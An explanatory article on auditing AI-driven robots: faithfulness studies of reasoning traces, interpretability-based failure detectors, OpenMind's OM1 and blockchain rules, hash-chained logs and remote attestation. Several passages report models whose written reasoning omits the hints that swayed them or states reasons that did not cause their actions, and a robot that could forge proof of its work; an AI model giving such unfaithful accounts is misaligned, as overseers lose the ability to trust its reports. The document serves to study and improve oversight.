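Researchers developed these tests on language models, which answer questions in text. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic, an AI company, cut reasoning traces short or inserted mistakes and checked whether the final answer changed. The same year, Turpin and colleagues gave models irrelevant cues, for example by arranging sample questions so that the right answer was always "A". The cues lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points, and the models' explanations rarely mentioned them.

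Anthropic applied the second method to models trained to reason at length. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave a model each multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with one, such as a note that a professor favoured a certain answer. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it. They then checked whether the trace mentioned the hint's influence. It did in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1.

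Both models date from early 2025, and the percentages may be quite different for current models. Leaving out an influence is a milder failure than inventing a reason. Some work cited by Manalu and colleagues warns against judging a trace unfaithful because of a single omission, since any short explanation leaves something out.

The hint experiment reveals a problem that swapping traces can miss. A driving model might slow down mainly because the car was already slowing, then write that it is yielding to a pedestrian who is really there. The sentence would be true and match the movement, but it would mislead people about what the car will do the next time a pedestrian appears while the car is at full speed.

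### Looking inside the network

Another way to find the real cause of a robot's action is to examine the network's internal activity, without relying on what it writes. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Häon, Stocking and colleagues compared patterns of activity inside two open robot models, OpenVLA and π0, with the words in the models' vocabularies. Some patterns corresponded to ideas such as speed and direction. Strengthening those patterns while the robot was working changed its movements accordingly, in simulation and on a real arm.

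The researchers changed the pattern and observed the effect, which is better evidence of a cause than a matching sentence. But knowing where a network represents "fast" explains only a small part of a movement. It doesn't show why the network made the robot move fast in a particular scene.

Predicting failure requires less understanding. In *SAFE* (2025), Gu, Ju and colleagues recorded the internal activity of OpenVLA and two versions of π0 during successful and failed attempts. They trained a small detector to estimate the likelihood of failure from that activity. The detector also worked on new tasks, which suggests that different failures produce somewhat similar activity inside the network. A robot with such a detector could stop and ask for help before it dropped something.

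Such a detector is less useful when the robot rarely fails, because a larger share of its alarms are false. Suppose it catches 90% of failures and wrongly raises an alarm in 10% of successful tasks. If the robot fails once in 100 tasks, 1,000 tasks would produce 9 correct alarms and 99 false ones, and a household would soon ignore them. In a laboratory where the robot fails half the time, nine out of ten alarms would be correct.

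These methods also need access to the network's internal activity, which Karnik and colleagues' checker doesn't, so the owner of a closed robot can't use them without the maker's help.

Even a company with full access to its own models doesn't yet rely on interpretability tools alone. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written by Jack Lindsey and published on December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team says it is moving away from trying to explain networks completely, which has proved difficult, and towards safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team says the tools are not reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic mainly studies language models, and there is little reason to expect robot models, which attract far fewer interpretability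 researchers, to be easier to interpret.

### Using a trace after an accident

In one of Karnik and colleagues' scenes, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it should move left because a stopped vehicle was blocking the right side of the lane. There was no such vehicle, but there was a stop sign ahead. Suppose a car had run the sign and hit someone. An investigator with the trace and the images would see at once that the vehicle did not exist, which could save weeks of looking for a faulty brake or camera.

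The investigator could then test the sentence by replaying the scene with the same seed, deleting the invented vehicle from the trace, and checking whether the car stops. If it does, the false belief about the vehicle probably contributed to the crash. If the car's path stays the same, the cause was somewhere else. Outsiders could run this test on Alpamayo because its weights are public. For a model that only its maker can run, they would have to ask the maker to run the test.

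A trace does more harm when people treat it as a reliable account of what the robot did and why. "Yielding to the cyclist" makes a car sound careful, and a jury that read it might blame the cyclist, although the car's path shows that it never slowed down. Temel warns that in safety-critical uses an unreliable explanation may be worse than none. Comparing the trace with the recorded speed would expose this error, but not a stated reason that fits the movement and had no part in causing it, as with ORION.

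Training could make such sentences more common. NVIDIA uses a model called AlpaJudge to score traces, and developers can use the scores as rewards. AlpaJudge was calibrated against human judgements of quality, and people can judge whether a reason makes sense much more easily than whether it was the real one. Rewarding good reasons should make traces more accurate about the road. It could also make false reasons more convincing, unless the training separately rewards paths that depend on what the trace says.

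A maker might still display a robot's trace to meet the Machinery Regulation's duty to keep operators informed of a machine's reasons. An inspector who checked only whether the trace made sense would have passed ORION.

Traces also take up very little storage. Recording a 100-character sentence ten times a second takes 3.6 megabytes an hour, a tiny fraction of what video needs. But if a maker kept only the traces, investigators would have an account of the accident and no way to check whether the stopped vehicle was there.

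## OpenMind's proposal: open software, public rules and shared ledgers

OpenMind, a start-up in San Francisco, proposes that outsiders should be able to inspect a robot's program, the rules it is supposed to follow and a permanent record of what it did, as well as its stated reasons. The company has published working software, but the parts meant to hold robots to account are mostly prototypes or plans.

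### The case for readable robots

In *How do you trust a robot you’ve never met?* (Liphardt, 2025), Jan Liphardt, OpenMind's founder and a Stanford bioengineering professor, begins with how people decide to trust strangers. Passengers can see an Uber driver's rating, for example, and parents rely on a school to vet its teachers. Nothing similar exists for robots, even though someone who hacked a household robot could use it to open the front door from inside.

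Liphardt wants anyone to be able to read a robot's code and look up its rules. The robot should log its decisions in plain language, so that an owner whose robot drops a tomato can ask why and understand the answer. It should also be able to show a track record, such as a tutoring robot's history of safe sessions. A software update could make that history out of date, just as it can make a robotaxi fleet's crash record out of date.

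The Fabric Foundation, a non-profit with similar aims, wants to "make machine behavior predictable and observable" and to keep power over intelligent machines decentralised. It plans to fund research and help build open systems for identifying machines, assigning them tasks and holding them accountable. The foundation calls itself independent, but it shares its name with FABRIC, a system that OpenMind announced for connecting robots.

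Some of the proposal's supporters would profit from it. OpenMind raised $20 million in 2025 from investors led by Pantera Capital, a cryptocurrency specialist, according to The Robot Report's *OpenMind raises $20M to connect intelligent machines* (2025). ROBO, a crypto token linked to the foundation, followed in February 2026. It traded at just under half a cent on November 9, according to FXEmpire's *Fabric Protocol (ROBO)*. Coinbase's *About Fabric Protocol* lists 2.2 billion tokens in circulation, which would be worth about $10 million in total at that price. Token holders gain if robots come to depend on the network, whether or not a blockchain is the best place to keep a robot's rules.

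### How OM1 turns the world into text

OpenMind's main product, OM1, is free software for controlling robots. OpenMind's *Architecture* describes how it works:

1. AI models turn camera images, sound, lidar readings and the robot's own condition into short written messages.
2. Another program combines the messages into a single paragraph about the robot's surroundings.
3. Language models read the paragraph and choose an action. A small one responds to urgent matters in about 300 milliseconds. A larger one in the cloud takes about two seconds, and a third criticises the robot's dealings with people every 30 seconds.
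4. A hardware layer turns the chosen action, such as picking up an apple, into motor commands.

In one respect, these messages are better evidence than the reasoning trace of a driving model like Alpamayo, which can steer from the images without following its trace. According to OpenMind, OM1's language models choose actions from the paragraph. If the paragraph did not mention a child behind the robot, an investigator would know that these models had no information about the child. The investigator could add the missing sentence and run the models again to see whether the robot would have stopped. The log would not show why the first step missed the child, and the investigator would still need to test whether any reasons the language models gave were faithful.

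OM1 is too slow to prevent many collisions. A person walking at 1.4 metres a second covers 42 centimetres in 300 milliseconds and 2.8 metres in two seconds, so the robot needs a faster safety controller underneath OM1.

Much of the software beneath OM1 is closed. OpenMind's *OM1*, the software's public code page, says that OM1 relies on the robot maker's own control software to accept commands such as "backflip" or "smile". In the public sample code, the command "shake paw" calls a Unitree function named Hello, but only Unitree can read the software that moves the leg. OM1 also doesn't replace a robot's firmware, so a Unitree G1 running it would presumably still send Unitree a status report every five minutes.

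The language models are often closed too. OM1 can connect to models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others, and these companies can change their models without any change to OM1's code. It can also use downloadable models on a local computer, which is better for auditing because the owner can keep an exact copy. The standard installation requires an account key from OpenMind, which charges for use beyond a monthly allowance. OpenMind also offers cloud services, including teleoperation, for the BrainPack, a computer that owners mount on the robot. Owners can't find out what happens on the company's servers by reading the code on the robot.

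### Rules on a public blockchain

Liphardt writes that OpenMind's robots download "immutable guardrails" from Ethereum when they start. Ethereum is a blockchain, a record that many computers keep so that no single party can quietly alter it. Ethereum can also run small programs called smart contracts. OpenMind's *Asimov Governance* describes a smart contract that stores the rules as text. The robot fetches the text and adds it to the instructions that its language models receive.

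The rules include the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws. A robot must not harm a human or allow one to come to harm. It must obey humans unless that conflicts with the first law, and protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two. OpenMind added that the robot must be kind and respectful, and must stay at least 50 centimetres from humans "unless explicitly instructed otherwise".

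Publishing the rules tells bystanders what a robot is supposed to do, which they otherwise could not know. But a runtime monitor could readily check only the distance rule, and even that rule's wording causes problems. *ERC-7777* (Liphardt, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), posted on an Ethereum forum, gives a slightly different version, "Do not approach humans closer than 50 cm". If a child runs up to a robot that is standing still, the robot has obeyed the forum version, but the published version requires it to back away, perhaps into somebody else. The published rule also doesn't specify who may give the instruction that lifts the limit.

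Asimov's first law is far vaguer. Suppose an elderly man asks his robot to bring a stepladder so that he can change a light bulb. He might fall, so bringing it could allow him to come to harm, but refusing might lead him to climb on a chair, which is more dangerous. Two engineers could disagree about which choice obeys the law, and the robot's logs would not show which of them was right.

The language model may also misinterpret a rule in its prompt or fail to apply it, and nothing in this arrangement stops the robot if that happens. DARPA, the American military's research agency, considers current safety methods inadequate for robots that take open-ended instructions in ordinary language.

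Robots may no longer be able to fetch these rules from the documented address. OpenMind stored them on Holesky, a test network where developers try out software, rather than on the main Ethereum blockchain. On September 1, 2025, the Ethereum Foundation announced that most of the network's computers would soon switch off (*Holešky Testnet Shutdown Announcement*, 2025). Liphardt's article appeared six weeks later, and OpenMind still named Holesky in March 2026. If the request fails, the documented function returns nothing, though the robot could fall back on rules in its own settings file. OpenMind may also have moved the public copy without updating the page, but a bystander who followed the company's instructions might find no rules.

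### Identities and compliance

The contract follows ERC-7777, a standard that OpenMind proposed in 2024 and that had reached the review stage of Ethereum's process. The standard lets the contract's owner issue a new set of rules, so the rules are not exactly immutable. But the old versions stay readable, and an investigator could look up which one applied on the day of an accident.

The standard also gives each robot a cryptographic identity. A secure chip in the robot holds a private key, and the blockchain lists the matching public key with the robot's maker, operator and serial number. To check a robot at the door, a resident's phone would send it a random number. The robot would sign the number, and the phone would use the public key to confirm that the signature came from that chip. This proves nothing about how the robot behaves, but it would be useful after an accident on a pavement,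 where a witness may not know whose robot it was.

Compliance is the weakest part of the proposal. The sample code in Ethereum's *ERC-7777* includes a function meant to report whether a robot has agreed to a rule and obeys it, but it returns "true" as soon as the robot has agreed. If a robot agreed to stay a metre away from people and then ran somebody over, its owner could record the violation, but the function would still return "true".

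That may be just an unfinished example. Liphardt and colleagues explained on the forum that a trusted party would check compliance outside the blockchain, because checking it on the blockchain can be too complex or expensive. In the sample, the trusted party is the owner of the robot's contract. The team accepts that someone else could do the checking, and someone else would have to for the result to mean much to the person the robot hit.

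### What a hash chain proves

OpenMind and its partners also want ledgers to hold records of what robots did. Such records usually rely on hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from data. In a hash chain, each fingerprint also depends on the one before.

In a simplified example, a robot logs its distance from the nearest person three times. It calculates a fingerprint for each reading by multiplying the previous fingerprint by 31, adding the new reading and keeping the last three digits. For the first reading, it uses 0 as the previous fingerprint.

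| Entry | Distance (cm) | Calculation | Fingerprint | Fingerprint if someone changes 45 to 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 | 31 × 0 + 123 = 123 | 123 | 123 |
| 2 | 45 | 31 × 123 + 45 = 3,858 | 858 | 888 |
| 3 | 140 | 31 × 858 + 140 = 26,738 | 738 | 668 |

The second reading breaks the 50-centimetre rule. If the owner later changes that reading to 75, every fingerprint from that point on changes too. The owner could recalculate them and present a log that looks consistent. But if the robot published the original last fingerprint, 738, on a public ledger at the time, anyone can see that it doesn't match the altered log, which ends in 668. The log itself can stay private until an investigator needs it.

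The toy formula makes it easy to hide a change, since also changing the third reading to 210 would bring the last fingerprint back to 738. Ethereum's hash function has about 10⁷⁷ possible fingerprints, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second log with the same fingerprint.

The chain proves that nobody has altered the entries since the robot published the fingerprint but, like a signature, it can't prove that they were true. If the robot had wrongly logged 75 originally, the ledger would hold 668. The chain also doesn't reveal events that the robot never logged. If the robot publishes a fingerprint only once an hour, somebody has up to an hour to change the newest entries.

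Symbiotic, a company working with OpenMind, claims that FABRIC would make robot actions "as provable as blockchain transactions". But a blockchain payment is itself an entry in the ledger, while for a physical action, such as a robot picking up a cup, the ledger contains only what some sensor or program reported about it.

### What is running at the end of 2026

OM1 runs on real robots. OpenMind released a test version in September 2025, with ready-made settings for the G1 and other machines, according to The Robot Report's *OpenMind launches OM1 Beta open-source, robot-agnostic operating system* (2025). Two months later it offered the BrainPack to developers, laboratories and early adopters, according to Robotics and Automation News (2025). In June 2026 it showed OM1 on a Unitree Go2 robot dog at a Microsoft conference, according to Blockchain.News' *OpenMind OM1 demos accelerate robot deployments*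 (2026). These reports rely mostly on the company's own statements, and none gives the number of robots using OM1 every day.

There is less evidence that robots use the public rules. Liphardt and colleagues reported in 2024 that they were testing them on four-legged robots around San Francisco, but OpenMind's own page still says "we are exploring" the system. The function that page documents belongs to the Python version of OM1, which OpenMind no longer maintains. According to a later edition of the code page, the company has moved to a faster version written in the Go language, which still lacks some of the old features.

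FABRIC is at an earlier stage. The *Fabric Protocol* entry in IQ.wiki, a cryptocurrency encyclopedia, describes prototypes on existing blockchains and a long-term plan for a separate blockchain for robots.

Chip.pl's *Chińskie roboty humanoidalne zdobywają Zachód. Pomaga im amerykańska firma OpenMind* (2026) reports that OpenMind also works with Unitree and two other Chinese makers, UBTech and LimX, and offers to host their software and data in the United States to help them get past regulatory barriers. US hosting might reassure a buyer who worries about servers in China, but the FCC's ban would still apply to new models built there.

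### A robot that had to prove its work

A university experiment has gone further than OpenMind's published demonstrations in connecting a robot's records to a blockchain. Groshev and Castelló Ferrer (2026), in *RODEO*, had a wheeled robot with an arm collect rubbish in their laboratory in Spain for three days in September 2025. Each job worked as follows:

1. The laboratory created a task and locked 100 tokens in a smart contract on an Ethereum test network.
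2. The robot picked up the item and dropped it in a smart bin, which used a camera to identify it and confirmed that it had gone in.
3. The robot submitted a recording of its movements and messages, including the bin's confirmation.
4. A program on the laboratory's server replayed the recording in a simulator at three times normal speed. It checked the robot's route, the arm's positions, the release of the gripper and the bin's message.
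5. If everything matched, the contract paid the robot. If not, the laboratory got its tokens back.

The robot also spent 200 tokens on each battery charge. It completed 51 rubbish tasks and 8 charges. A rubbish task took a median of 3.2 minutes, and the check took another 1.1. The check is quick enough for paying a cleaner but far too slow for stopping a robot that is doing something dangerous.

With 51 tasks at 100 tokens each and eight charges at 200, the robot should have gained 3,500 tokens, but its reported balance rose by only 2,100, from 2,000 to 4,100. Fourteen unpaid tasks would account for the difference, though Groshev and Castelló Ferrer don't mention any. They also calculate that the robot earned enough for 88 more hours of operation, but at 200 tokens for eight hours, 2,100 tokens would buy only ten full charges, or 80 hours. The tokens had no value outside the experiment, so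 these errors matter mainly because the paper presents the ledger as a way to make every payment auditable.

More importantly, nobody tried to cheat, though Groshev and Castelló Ferrer acknowledge that a robot could submit invented messages or replay old data. The bin also sent a confirmation, but it reached the checker inside the robot's own recording, so the robot could have forged it. The researchers suggest sealing or signing recordings with secure hardware, but the robot's software could still make up a message before the hardware signed it. It would be better for the bin to sign its own message.

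The check also tested only whether the robot had done the job, so a robot that knocked over a student's laptop on the way to the bin would probably still have been paid.

### Does the robot run the published code?

Open code is of little use to an owner whose robot runs different code. OpenMind recommends downloading a ready-made version of OM1 instead of building it from the source code. This is normal and convenient, but the owner then has to trust that the download matches the source code.

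Released software doesn't always match its public code. In 2024 the engineer Andres Freund found a backdoor in XZ Utils, an open compression tool that many Linux systems use. The script that activated it was in the released files but not in the public code repository, so anyone who read only the repository would have missed it.

Reproducible builds address this problem. Developers keep every detail of the conversion from source code to program the same, including the tools and time stamps, so that the same source always produces an identical file. Several people can then build the program independently and compare its hash with that of the official download. OpenMind's installation instructions don't include this comparison.

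The owner still has to find out which program is on the robot, and remote attestation can help. As the robot starts, it calculates a hash of each program before running it, and a secure chip stores the results. An outsider sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the hashes. The outsider then compares the signed hashes with those of the published version. Because the random number is new each time, the robot can't reuse an old answer.

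ERC-7777 provides most of what this requires, since it stores a signed fingerprint of the robot's software. But in the sample code, the robot signs only the random number when it answers a challenge. Its answer therefore shows that the right chip is present, but not which software is running. Signing the random number and the software fingerprint together would fix this.

Even good attestation has limits. It identifies the software the robot started with, but an attacker may have taken control of that software since. It covers only the parts the robot measures, which may leave out the motor controllers, and it can't cover a language model in another company's cloud unless that company provides attestation too. Makers could also use it against owners, by refusing updates or cloud services to any robot whose software the owner has changed.

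Attestation is most useful when combined with open code. With attestation, the railway could have learned that almost every Newag train had a different version of the software. But without the source code, it would still have had to hire someone to find the locks.

### Does open code help attackers more than defenders?

Attackers can read published code too. They need only one flaw, which may let them attack every robot of the same model. A published fix also reveals the flaw to them before all owners have installed the update, and robots may go months without one.

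On the other hand, more people can look for flaws and fix them. The security engineer Ross Anderson argued in 2002 that, under fairly standard assumptions about testing, opening the code helps attackers and defenders equally. Who benefits in practice then depends on who looks. OpenSSL, open software that protected a large share of the world's websites, contained a serious flaw called Heartbleed for two years before anyone reported it in 2014. Freund, by contrast, caught the XZ backdoor within weeks, after noticing that logins were taking half a second longer than usual.

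Openness is probably the better choice for robots. Closed code did not stop researchers from taking over Unitree's robots, and Azdoufal used an AI assistant to reverse-engineer a DJI vacuum. As AI tools improve, secrecy will protect makers less. It will still hold back honest researchers, who, unlike criminals, have to worry about warranties, licences and lawsuits like Newag's.

Defenders also need to be able to install a repair. If the code had been open, someone else could have fixed the Bluetooth flaw in Unitree's robots while the company was still working on it, but owners could have installed the fix only if the robots accepted software that Unitree had not approved.
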